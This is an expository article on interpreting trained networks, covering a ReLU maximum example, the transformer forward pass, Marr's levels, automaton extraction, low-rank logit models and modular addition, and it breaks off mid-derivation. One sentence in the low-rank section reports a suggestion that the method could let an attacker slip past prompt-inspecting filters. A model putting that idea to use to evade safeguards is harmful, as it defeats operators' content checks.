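# Stating the algorithms that trained neural networks implement: numerical, behavioural and algorithmic descriptions of language models

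## Numbers, behaviour and algorithm as descriptions of a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the function's general form, called the architecture, and a training procedure then gradually changes the weights until the outputs fit a large body of examples. A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a score for every piece of text that might come next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Nobody writes instructions for how the network should add two numbers, close a bracket or recall a name from an earlier paragraph. If a trained network can do these things, it uses methods that training produced and that exist only as patterns in the weights.

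Researchers who have a network's weights can run it on any input and read every intermediate number, but they lack a statement of the algorithm it implements. Interpretability, the field that tries to supply such statements, has had successes with particular behaviours, but according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), its methods still fall far short of explaining everything language models do.

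Three kinds of description of a trained network are easily confused. The *numerical description* is the formulas of the network's architecture and the values of all its weights. A *behavioural description* gives the output for each input but not how the network computes it. An *algorithmic description* is a procedure in named steps over named variables that a person can follow and run without the network. It can be an English sentence, a formula, a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads symbols) or a program in a language such as RASP, whose operations mirror those of a language model. A description's faithfulness is how closely it agrees with the network, either in outputs alone or in internal steps as well.

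### A network that returns the larger of two numbers

A very small network shows how the three kinds of description come apart. Its only ingredient besides addition and multiplication is the rectifier, ReLU(t), which returns t when t is positive and zero otherwise. The network has two inputs, x and y, and three hidden units, one for each rectifier:

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

For x = 3 and y = 5, the hidden units take the values 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. For x = 5 and y = 3, they take the values 2, 3 and 0, and the output is again 5. The hidden units' values, which depend on the input, are the network's activations.

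The network's output is always the larger of the two numbers. This follows from two identities that Myrisiotis (2026) uses in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*: max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t) and t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). The second is needed because the network has no direct connection from input to output, so t has to pass through the rectifiers, and a single rectifier would output zero whenever t was negative.

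The numerical description lists the hidden units' incoming weights as (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their outgoing weights as 1, 1 and −1. The behavioural description is "returns the larger number". The algorithmic description is "take y, and if x exceeds y, add the excess".

Doubling the first unit's incoming weights to (2, −2) and halving its outgoing weight to ½ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because ReLU(2t) = 2 ReLU(t). On (5, 3), for example, the unit's activation is 4 instead of 2, but its contribution to the output is still ½ × 4 = 2. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so infinitely many numerical descriptions correspond to the same behaviour and, on any sensible reading, the same algorithm.

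The algorithm can change too while the behaviour stays put. The formula (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2 starts from the midpoint of the two numbers and adds half the distance between them; for (3, 5) that is 4 + 1 = 5. It follows from another identity in Myrisiotis's paper, |A − B| = 2 max(A, B) − A − B. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), a network with four hidden units can carry it out:

½ ReLU(x + y) − ½ ReLU(−x − y) + ½ ReLU(x − y) + ½ ReLU(y − x)

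In exact arithmetic, no series of queries could distinguish this network from the first one, but their activations differ. The first network's hidden units hold the same values, 0, 5 and 0, on the inputs (3, 5) and (4, 5), so the hidden layer does not contain the distance between x and y, which is 2 for the first input and 1 for the second. The second network's last two units do contain that distance.

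A less obvious pair of algorithms computes the maximum of six numbers. The familiar one is a knockout tournament, in which the winners of each round of pairwise comparisons meet in the next; for six inputs it takes three hidden layers. Myrisiotis gives a network that needs only two, with 17 and 41 units, and proves by hand that it is correct for all real inputs. The network uses an identity, found by computer search, that places the six numbers on the corners of a hexagon, takes the maxima over its edges and short diagonals, and combines them through 39 absolute values. After the first round of comparisons, this method does not resemble a tournament. Every weight is a multiple of 1/6, and a reader who saw only the weights would be unlikely to guess that the network computes a maximum.

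### The forward pass of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 splitting "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model turns each token into a row of d numbers, its embedding, and adds numbers that mark the token's position. A text of n tokens becomes a table X with n rows and d columns, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this table and adds it to the table. The model then uses the last row of the final table to compute the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.

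The passage from tokens to logits is the forward pass. Becker-Kahn (2024), in *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, writes it out as a single mathematical function, which comes down to a few lines:

| Step | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Embedding | X = T·E + P |
| One attention head, h | h(X) = A·X·V·O, where A = softmax(X·Q·Kᵀ·Xᵀ + M) |
| Attention layer | Y = X + the sum of h(X) over all heads |
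| MLP layer | Z = Y + m(Y), where m(y) = σ(y·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂ for each row y |
| Logits | the last row of the final Z, times U |

T records the token at each position. The matrices E, P, Q, K, V, O, W₁, W₂ and U and the vectors b₁ and b₂ hold the weights. Each attention head has its own Q, K, V and O, and each layer has its own heads or its own multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention and MLP steps alternate, many times in a large model.

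An attention head moves information between positions. The product X·Q·Kᵀ·Xᵀ gives a score for every pair of positions, and the mask M sets the score to minus infinity wherever a token would use information from a later one. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into non-negative shares that add up to one. The head uses these shares to average the current and earlier rows of X, multiplies the result by V and O, and adds it to the residual stream. An MLP layer works on each row separately and has the same structure as the small maximum network. It computes weighted sums, applies a rectifier or a smooth variant of it (σ), and computes weighted sums again.

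A last softmax converts the logits into probabilities. To write text, the system picks a token, appends it and runs the forward pass again.

(Becker-Kahn's printed formulas contain two slips. The softmax there divides by the total of the whole matrix when it should divide by the total of each row, and the expanded formula for a block drops the attention output from the running sum. The notes also leave out layer normalisation, which in GPT-2 rescales each row to a standard mean and spread before every layer and before the logits.)

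Klein (2025) stresses in *What do Language Models Model?* that the residual stream changes throughout a forward pass, while the weights have already been fixed by training. A claim about what a model is doing with a particular sentence is therefore about its activations, while a claim about what it does in general has to trace back to its weights.

### Two complete descriptions that explain little

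These formulas and the values of the weights make up a complete numerical description. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights. Everything the model does can be calculated from this description, but a reader can't look up in it whether the model adds by carrying digits. A single weight means little by itself, since rescaling can change a 1 to a 2 or a 1,000 without affecting the model's output. For this reason, Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, count networks as black boxes even when every weight can be inspected.

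He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recall that a map of all the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough by itself to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour. The parallel with trained networks is imperfect, because a network's weights and formulas are a full set of working equations and the worm's map is not. This makes it more striking that the weights and formulas are so hard to read.

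The other complete description would be a table of every input with its output. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) introduced GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 of them at a time. It therefore has 50,257^1024, or about 10^4814, possible full-length inputs. Shorter inputs add almost nothing to that total, but even a table of only the four-token inputs would be impractical, because there are about 6.4 × 10^18 of them and running them all at a billion per second would take about two centuries.

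Any behavioural record of a language model is therefore a sample, unless someone finds a rule that compresses the model's behaviour, as "returns the larger number" does for the maximum network. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that the companies that built many leading systems do not release the weights. Outsiders can therefore only sample the behaviour of those systems.

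Even a full table of a network's inputs and outputs would not show how the network produces those outputs. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in 1981 with an imaginary machine, now usually called Blockhead, which converses as well as an adult but only by looking up each reply in an enormous store that its programmers filled in advance. Millière and Buckner take up the case because language models can memorise large parts of their training text. They propose to treat "it is merely a Blockhead" as a null hypothesis and to look for evidence against it, some of which must come from inside the network.

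### Where Marr's levels fit and where they do not

Cognitive scientists faced a similar problem with brains, and many of them use a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. Marr's computational level describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures that carry out the solution, and the implementation level describes their physical form. He and colleagues illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it may use decimal numerals, starting from the last digit and carrying. At the implementation level, it may be made of gears or silicon.

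Marr's scheme has implementation, algorithmic and computational levels. Numerical description seems to match the first and algorithmic description the second, but the history of the scheme counts against matching behavioural description with the third. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that an earlier version, which he had drawn up with Werner Reichardt, distinguished circuits, algorithms and behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI systems, does equate its own behavioural level with Marr's computational one, and it splits his implementation level into three.

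Ku and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. A behavioural description records these two percentages. An analysis at Marr's computational level explains the gap and could have predicted it. The model was trained to predict text, so it should do better when the correct answer is a common string, and 30 is presumably more common in text than 29. This explanation refers to the purpose of the training, which is not part of a list of the model's inputs and outputs.

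The numerical description also fits the lowest level of the scheme only loosely, because weights are numbers and the same weights can run on quite different chips. The original scheme, in Marr and Poggio's (1976) *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels and separated the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware that realises them. The numerical description belongs with the mechanisms. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) observe in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* that software engineers draw a comparable line between software and hardware.

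The middle level fits best, provided the description includes what the numbers stand for. Davies and Khakzar note that one can satisfy Marr's definition trivially by calling the forward pass the algorithm. But the table of formulas above is the same for a model that adds correctly and for one with random weights, so it cannot distinguish them. It also identifies its variables only by their coordinates. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and some explanations may need to mention both.

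### What a description has to withstand

A proposed algorithmic description is more useful if it can run without the network and is shorter than the weights. A program or a formula produces outputs that a reader can check, whereas a label such as "this attention head looks for names" does not. A rule book with a billion entries may be correct, but it is as unreadable as the weights it describes.

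Descriptions also differ in coverage. Some come with a proof that they hold for all inputs. More often, researchers measure match accuracy, the share of tested inputs on which the description and the network give the same answer. Match accuracy depends heavily on the sample. For example, "return the second number" has a match accuracy of 100% for the maximum network on any sample in which the second number is always the larger.

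The remaining requirement is that the description correctly predict how the output changes under an intervention, or patch, in which a researcher overwrites an activation in the middle of a run. Suppose the first maximum network runs on (3, 5), but its first hidden unit is set to 4, the value it takes on (9, 5). The output becomes 4 + 5 = 9, as "take y, add the excess" predicts. In the midpoint network, the equivalent patch copies the values of the two distance units, 4 and 0, from (9, 5) into the run on (3, 5). The output becomes the old midpoint plus half the new distance, or 4 + 2 = 6. The two networks give the same output on every ordinary input but different outputs under the patch, each consistent with its own algorithm.

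For descriptions of the first network the verdicts are these:

| Description | Runs without the network | Inputs covered | Shorter than the weights | Survives interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The nine weights and the formula | No, running them is running the network | All | No | Yes, trivially |
| A table of 10,000 tested pairs | Yes | The sample | No | Makes no prediction |
| "Return the larger number" | Yes | All | Yes | Makes no prediction |
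| "Take y, add any excess of x" | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
| "Midpoint plus half the distance" | Yes | All | Yes | No |

When applied to language models, the same technique is called activation patching. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), the strictest established meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" requires causal evidence of this kind. Testing only inputs and outputs does not meet that standard, and neither does finding that an activation correlates with a feature of the text.

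Their example is the induction head. Given the sequence ABABA, a model can predict B because certain attention heads search for an earlier A and others attend to the token that followed it. This is a real piece of an algorithm, but only a piece. It leaves open how the model recognises the repeating pattern in the first place and how it gets from attending to B to predicting B. Some researchers, Saphra and Wiegreffe report, want to reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that trace the whole path from input to output, a demand that would exclude most early work in the field. (The theory of causal abstraction states formally when a simpler causal model counts as a faithful simplification of a detailed one.)

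### "Only matrix multiplication"

A language model needs its rectifiers, softmax and normalisation as well as its matrix multiplications. A common objection to searching for higher-level descriptions, that a language model is only matrix multiplication, is therefore false if taken literally. Multiplying by a series of fixed matrices is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, and a single matrix cannot compute even the maximum of two numbers. If it mapped (3, 5) to 5, it would have to map (−3, −5) to −5, but the larger of those two numbers is −3.

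A language model does nothing but multiply, add, exponentiate and rectify. Some critics argue that a model could not have some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely linear algebra, statistics or next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner call this pattern of argument the Redescription Fallacy. The same reasoning would imply that a piano could not produce harmony because it consists of hammers that strike strings, and that a brain could not think because it consists of neurons that fire. Klein adds that the argument undermines itself, since it would also imply that no computer really does linear algebra, because underneath there are only logic gates.

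The maximum network shows why the inference fails. The network only subtracts, rectifies and adds. It is also true that it takes y and adds any excess of x over y, and false that it computes a midpoint. All three statements are about the same nine weights, but which of the last two is true cannot be determined from the list of permitted operations, because it depends on how the operations are combined.

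The reply rebuts an argument against higher-level descriptions, but it is not evidence for any particular one. A network that merely looked up its answers would also be more than "only" arithmetic. The reply is also compatible with some reasoning from low-level facts to high-level conclusions. Millière and Buckner accept such reasoning if there is evidence that a system of the given kind is incapable of the process in question.

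Klein accepts their point and tries to provide an argument of that form. Klein argues that human language requires representations with more structure than an ordered list, such as graphs, and that the operations a transformer performs on its residual stream support ordered lists at best. Klein archived the draft with some reservations, and both premises are open to dispute. But they concern what the architecture can represent, which researchers can examine with mathematics and experiments.

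## Automata and low-rank models learned from a network's answers

A language model's full table of inputs and outputs is too large to write out, but a short rule might generate the same table. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have developed methods for finding such rules by querying a system without looking inside it. The early methods produce finite automata. Later ones produce related models that can handle probabilities, and since 2025 researchers have tried these methods on language models with billions of weights.

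### The L* algorithm

Dana Angluin published the standard algorithm, L*, in 1987. It finds the smallest finite automaton that accepts exactly the strings in some unknown set. The learner can ask a teacher two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string is in the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

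The learner records the answers in a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. Each entry shows whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the set. The learner treats two prefixes with identical rows as the same state until a new suffix gives them different entries. Suppose the unknown set consists of the strings of a's and b's in which the number of b's is a multiple of three.

1. The only column at first is the empty suffix. Membership queries show that the empty string and "a" are in the set and "b" is not, so "b" needs a state of its own. Two more queries show that "ba" and "bb" are not in the set either.
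2. The learner can now build an automaton with two states. It moves from the accepting state to the rejecting state at the first b and stays there, so it accepts the strings without any b.
3. The learner submits this automaton in an equivalence query, and the teacher returns the counterexample "bbb".
4. The learner adds "bbb" and its prefixes as rows. The rows for "b" and "bb" are still identical, but one more b turns the first into "bb", which is out, and the second into "bbb", which is in. They cannot be the same state, so the learner adds the suffix "b" as a column.
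5. The table now has three different rows. The learner builds an automaton with three states, which keeps track of the remainder after division by three, and the teacher accepts it.

| Prefix | followed by nothing | followed by b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | in | out |
| b | out | out |
| bb | out | in |
| bbb | in | out |

Every counterexample reveals at least one new state. If the smallest correct automaton has n states, the learner submits at most n − 1 incorrect automata, and the number of membership queries grows only polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

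### A network in the role of the teacher

Before transformers, most neural networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time, updating a row of numbers called its hidden state at each symbol. A recurrent network trained to accept or reject strings can serve as the teacher in L*, because running it on a string answers a membership query.

The equivalence query is hard to answer because each run shows only whether the network accepts one string, and no finite number of runs covers all strings. The simplest substitute, which Angluin discussed, is to compare the automaton with the network on random strings and use any disagreement as a counterexample. If the two agree on 300 random strings, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1% of strings drawn in the same way. This is much weaker than showing that they agree on every string. For example,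 a network might accept every string of a's and b's except those containing one particular sequence of 20 symbols. Fewer than one in 12,000 random 100-symbol strings contain that sequence, so a thousand tests would miss the exception more than nine times out of ten.

The limit of n − 1 wrong automata is also of little use here, because n may be very large. A hidden state of 100 32-bit numbers can take 2^3200 values. Such a network is technically a finite automaton when it runs on a real computer, but it may have too many states for anyone to write down.

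In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav found a better substitute, which uses the network's hidden states but not its weights. They divided the space of hidden states into regions to build a second, rough automaton, and compared it with the one from L*. When the two automata disagreed on a string, they ran the network on it. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. If the second automaton was wrong, its regions were too coarse and they split one. This method can find counterexamples that random testing would usually miss. But when it finds no more disagreements, it has shown only that two approximations of the network agree with each other.

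Transformers have since displaced recurrent networks in language modelling, but parts of that work are still in use. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) adapts the splitting step to transducers, which are automata that rewrite strings, for instance "run" into "runs". It combines this step with a method from the early 1990s that runs a network on many strings, groups similar hidden states into clusters and treats each cluster as a state of the automaton. Clustering worked well for networks trained on small artificial languages. Ginn and colleagues cite a theoretical reason to expect this, which is Casey's 1996 proof that a recurrent network that robustly learns such a language must organise its hidden states to correspond to the automaton.

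The clusters were less distinct on real words, and Ginn and colleagues changed the network's training to separate them. Their extracted transducers inflected between 38% and 99% of unseen test words correctly, depending on the language, while transducers handwritten by linguistics students scored between 67% and 100%. These percentages measure agreement with the right answer, not match accuracy, so a transducer could score well and still get different words wrong than its network does.

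### Weighted automata and the rank of the Hankel matrix

A language model gives probabilities, so a description of it has to output numbers where a finite automaton outputs a verdict. A weighted automaton with k states does this by keeping a row of k numbers. It starts from a fixed row α, multiplies it by a k × k matrix A for each symbol it reads, and finally multiplies by a fixed column β:

f(w₁w₂…wₙ) = α · A(w₁) · A(w₂) · … · A(wₙ) · β

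The number of states in the smallest weighted automaton for a function f equals the rank of f's Hankel matrix H. This infinite matrix has a row for every prefix p and a column for every suffix s, and each entry is f(ps), the value of f on the prefix followed by the suffix. The table in L* is a finite part of such a matrix, with "in" and "out" in place of 1 and 0. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others.

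*Neural Network Based Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (2017) proves the easy half of this theorem in a few lines. After reading a prefix, the automaton holds a row of k numbers. Multiplying the suffix's matrices and β together gives a column of k numbers, and the output is the product of the row and the column. H is therefore the product of a matrix with k columns and a matrix with k rows, so its rank is at most k. The learning methods depend on the less obvious half, that any factorisation of this kind yields an automaton.

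Take the function that is 1 for strings with an even number of b's and 0 for all others. Part of its Hankel matrix looks like this:

| Prefix | (empty) | a | b | bb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table has only two different rows, however far one extends it. One is for prefixes with an even number of b's and the other for prefixes with an odd number. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. One can read the automaton from the four entries for the prefixes and suffixes "(empty)" and "b". Its starting row is (1, 0), the matrix for a leaves the row unchanged, the matrix for b swaps its two numbers, and β selects the first number. On "bab" the row changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), stays there, and returns to (1, 0), so the output is 1.

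Weights can also reduce the number of states needed. Let f be the number of b's in a string. An ordinary automaton would need a new state for each additional b. But the entry for p and s is the number of b's in p plus the number in s. This sum is the product of the row (b's in p, 1) and the column (1, b's in s), and the rank is again 2.

Learning methods originally estimated the entries of the Hankel matrix H by counting strings in a sample. *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (2018) instead fills in blocks of the matrix by querying a trained network. Many networks have a Hankel matrix of infinite rank, so no weighted automaton can match them exactly. For these networks, *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (2021) derives a near-optimal automaton of any chosen size, but only when the alphabet has one letter.

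### From a one-layer transformer to a weighted automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) extended this programme to transformers in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. Their transformer is far simpler than a real language model. It has one layer with one attention head, no MLP and no positional encoding, and it returns a single number for a whole string. They first reduced the transformer to a recurrent network, then reduced that network to a weighted automaton.

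The first step is exact. An attention head computes an average of one value per token, with weights that depend on each token's score. A recurrent network can compute the same average by storing the total weight so far and the average so far, and mixing in each new token according to its share of the new total. If two tokens have equal scores and the values 4 and 10, the stored average is 4 after the first and 7 after the second, which is what the head would return. (The printed construction then divides by the total weight once more, which would give 3.5. This looks like a slip, and the equivalence holds without it.)

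Reading this as a machine that runs from left to right raises a problem, because the scores depend on the last token of the string, which the recurrent network has not yet reached when it starts. With one layer and no position numbers, a simple but wasteful solution is for the network to keep a separate total and average for every token in the vocabulary. This doesn't work with more layers, because the scores then depend on the whole preceding text.

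The second step is approximate. Agarwal and colleagues query the recurrent network to fill in the Hankel matrix for prefixes and suffixes up to some length θ, replace the matrix with the closest one of rank r, and build an automaton with r states from the new matrix. If the original matrix has rank r, the automaton is exact for all strings up to length θ. Otherwise, the error on any such string is at most the size of the part of the matrix discarded in the approximation, times a factor that grows polynomially with θ, the vocabulary size and r.

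The approximation is necessary even for a trivial attention head. Suppose a head weights all tokens equally and assigns the value 1 to b and 0 to a, so that it outputs the share of b's in the string. For a prefix of i b's and a suffix of j a's, the Hankel entry is i/(i + j). In a table of these fractions, each new row is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so the rank is infinite and no finite weighted automaton computes the head exactly.

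Agarwal and colleagues have a bound on the error but have not implemented the method, so the error in practice is unknown. The obstacle is the size of the matrix, which grows exponentially with θ. With GPT-2's vocabulary, even two-token prefixes and suffixes would require running the model on all 6.4 × 10^18 four-token inputs. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical version of the equivalence query, which compares samples of a model's output with a known automaton, but the number of samples it needs also grows exponentially with θ.

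The number of states is a poor guide to which languages are easy for transformers. A transformer can compute the share of b's in a string with one attention head, although this function has infinite rank. The language of strings with an even number of b's has rank 2, but *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) reports that no transformer whose heads each attend to a single position can recognise it, either as a classifier or as a language model. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) reports a similar limit for transformers with ordinary softmax attention and fixed-precision numbers. These transformers match exactly those automata that never return to a state after leaving it, and the automaton for an even number of b's returns to its starting state at every second b. In the paper's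 experiments, transformers trained on languages inside this class made no errors on strings longer than any in training, while those trained on languages outside it consistently made errors, whatever the learning rate or random seed.

### The logit matrix of a language model

Hankel matrices of probabilities do not suit real language models. Two randomly chosen openings of a text have almost no likely continuations in common, so their rows hardly overlap and neither helps to predict the other. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, put logits in the matrix in place of probabilities. Each row belongs to a history h, and each column to a future f together with a possible next token z. The entry is the logit of z after h and f, shifted so that the logits over the whole vocabulary average zero:

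L(h, (f, z)) = log Pr(z | h f) − the mean of log Pr(z′ | h f) over all tokens z′

Taking logarithms can greatly reduce the rank of a model's probability matrix. Suppose the history is 20 symbols, each +1 or −1, and the model repeats them in order with occasional random errors. The matrix of probabilities has a row for each of the 2^20 histories (about a million), and these rows are linearly independent, so its rank is 2^20. But the logit of +1 at the i-th step is a constant times the i-th symbol of the history. Every row of the logit matrix is therefore a weighted sum of the same 20 rows, and its rank is 20.

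For the empty future, low rank follows from the architecture. A transformer's last step multiplies a row of d numbers by the matrix U, so the matrix of next-token logits has rank at most d. Golowich and colleagues show that this does not limit the rank for longer futures, which could grow exponentially with the future's length. Whether it does in trained models must be tested by experiment.

They tested five small open models, which were OLMo with 1 and 7 billion weights, Llama and Gemma with about 1 billion each, and Mamba, a recurrent model rather than a transformer, with 1.4 billion. They used up to 10,000 Wikipedia snippets as histories and up to 10,000 as futures. Further tests used snippets from scientific papers, program code, mathematics and web pages. A full matrix would have had about 10^13 entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future.

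None of the matrices has exactly low rank. How well a low-rank matrix can approximate them depends on how fast their singular values fall, where each singular value measures how much a further unit of rank contributes. In the trained models the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α usually just above ½ and about 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. When α is above ½, a fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, but when α is below ½, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. For OLMo-1b before any training, α was about 0.374, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

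Golowich and colleagues also converted the low-rank matrices back into next-token probabilities and compared these with the model's. The average discrepancy fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, and the curve barely changed when they shrank the matrix to a sixteenth of its entries. They take this as a sign that the pattern would hold for the full matrix, which nobody can compute.

An α of 0.536 is only slightly above the threshold, though. At that value, the discarded part of the matrix shrinks as r^(−0.036), so halving it would take about 230 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues also observe that the fitted α tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. The sequel, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), measures the average error per logit in OLMo2-1b on 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens. This error falls as r^(−0.1),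 so going from rank 5 to rank 500 removes only about 37% of it. These matrices are approximately low rank compared with random ones, but an approximation with a rank of a few hundred still leaves out a good deal.

A low-rank approximation captures enough of the model's behaviour to generate text. If a prompt's row is close to a weighted sum of other rows, the same weighted sum of the model's logits on those other histories should approximate its logits on the prompt. Golowich and colleagues tested this with OLMo-1b on 50 Wikipedia prompts, using 40,000 other histories. They fitted the weights on 10,000 futures, which required querying the model on the prompt, and then generated 15 tokens without showing the model the prompt again. The resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model given only the last five tokens.

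Golowich and colleagues shuffled all the tokens among the histories, and separately among the futures, so that both became nonsense. The method still beat these baselines, but by a smaller margin. For a prompt about a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, some continuations dealt with the station's local ownership and its broadcasts to Tulsa, even though every history the model saw during generation was a jumble of unrelated words. Golowich and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use this to get past filters that inspect prompts, but they leave that possibility for later work.

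### Learning a low-rank model from queries

A model whose logit matrix has rank exactly d is equivalent to a simple recurrent machine called an input-switched affine network. Like a weighted automaton, this machine keeps d numbers and multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position. Unlike a weighted automaton, it passes the result through a softmax to get probabilities for the next token.

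Text samples alone are not enough to learn such a machine efficiently. Even a machine of rank 2 can encode the noisy parity problem, in which a learner must find which hidden subset of bits determines an answer that is often corrupted. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method can solve this problem from samples. The follow-up paper therefore lets the learner submit any text and see the logits for the next token.

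At each position, the learner samples histories from the model and selects a set of basis histories whose weighted sums approximate the others. To continue a text, it expresses the text so far as a weighted sum of the basis histories and combines their logits with the same weights. Because there are exponentially many possible futures, it checks these weighted sums on only a short list of them. It then samples new texts from the model and tests its predictions on them. When a prediction fails, it adds the future on which it failed to the list and starts again.

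The learner works like L*, but with sampled text in place of the perfect teacher. When a prediction fails, the learner treats it as a counterexample and adds it as a new column. Each counterexample reveals a direction that the listed futures had missed, much as a counterexample in L* reveals a new state. Because there are only d directions, the number of columns added at each position is roughly proportional to d. The weights in the sums could grow exponentially over a long text, so the learner solves for the weights at all positions together, under a fixed limit on their size.

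Golowich and colleagues prove that the procedure takes polynomial time and yields a model close to the original in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of texts. In their first paper, they proved such a result only for models with exactly low rank. The new theorem allows errors in the low-rank approximation, provided they are small on average over typical text. This is enough because every query joins pieces of two sampled texts with at most two arbitrary tokens, so the queries stay close to text the model might produce.

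The theorem requires the error to shrink quickly with the rank d, as 1/d^C for a sufficiently large constant C. The measured exponent for OLMo2-1b is only about 0.1, which means that doubling the rank removes about 7% of the error, so the guarantee does not currently cover this model. The paper also reports a test of a simplified version of the algorithm, with rank 4,000, on TinyStories-8M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. The output is readable but odd. In one story, for example, an upset baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

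### Predicting outputs without naming steps

A learned model of this kind can run without the original network, but only its rank is small. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an input-switched affine network of rank 500 has a 500 × 500 matrix for every token, or 25 billion numbers, at each position in the text. OLMo-1b itself has about one billion weights, and a person could not follow either set of numbers.

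The low-rank structure is also largely the same across networks. Golowich and colleagues found that the relationships among histories overlapped substantially for every pair of trained models they compared, including pairs of Mamba and a transformer. Mamba and a transformer process text by different operations, so the structure their logit matrices share probably reflects the text they learned from more than how either one computes. Low logit rank is therefore an interesting property of language models in general, but weak evidence about which algorithm any one of them implements.

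However many queries it makes, a method that uses only a network's answers must return the same description for the two small networks that compute a maximum, although their algorithms differ.

A small automaton is an algorithm that a person can follow. For example, the automaton that recognizes strings with an even number of b's switches between two states at every b. But a network with the same outputs might count all the b's first and check only at the end whether the total is even. Distinguishing these two algorithms would require intervening on the activation thought to hold the current state.

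## Reading the algorithm for modular addition from the weights

Modular addition is the best-known case in which researchers recovered a trained network's algorithm by looking inside it. In modular addition, sums wrap around at some number p, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 when p = 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and worked out by hand how the networks arrive at the answer.

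### From embeddings to circles

Their main network adds modulo 113. It reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and returns a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 hidden units, and no layer normalisation. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes this kind of set-up as still widely used. Nanda and colleagues also applied weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights, so weights stay large only if they help to fit the training data.

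The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the pairs left out of training. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The analysis began with the embeddings, which represent each number from 0 to 112 by 128 coordinates. Each coordinate therefore has a list of 113 values, one for each number. Fourier analysis rewrites any such list as a sum of waves, where a wave of frequency k completes k full cycles over the list. An arbitrary list needs all 56 possible frequencies. In the trained network's embeddings, only six frequencies were appreciable, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

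A cosine and a sine of the same frequency are the coordinates of a point on a circle. For each of these key frequencies, then, the embedding places the number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers modulo 113 amounts to adding their angles, because a full turn makes no difference. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

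sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

A third identity turns these coordinates into a score for each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

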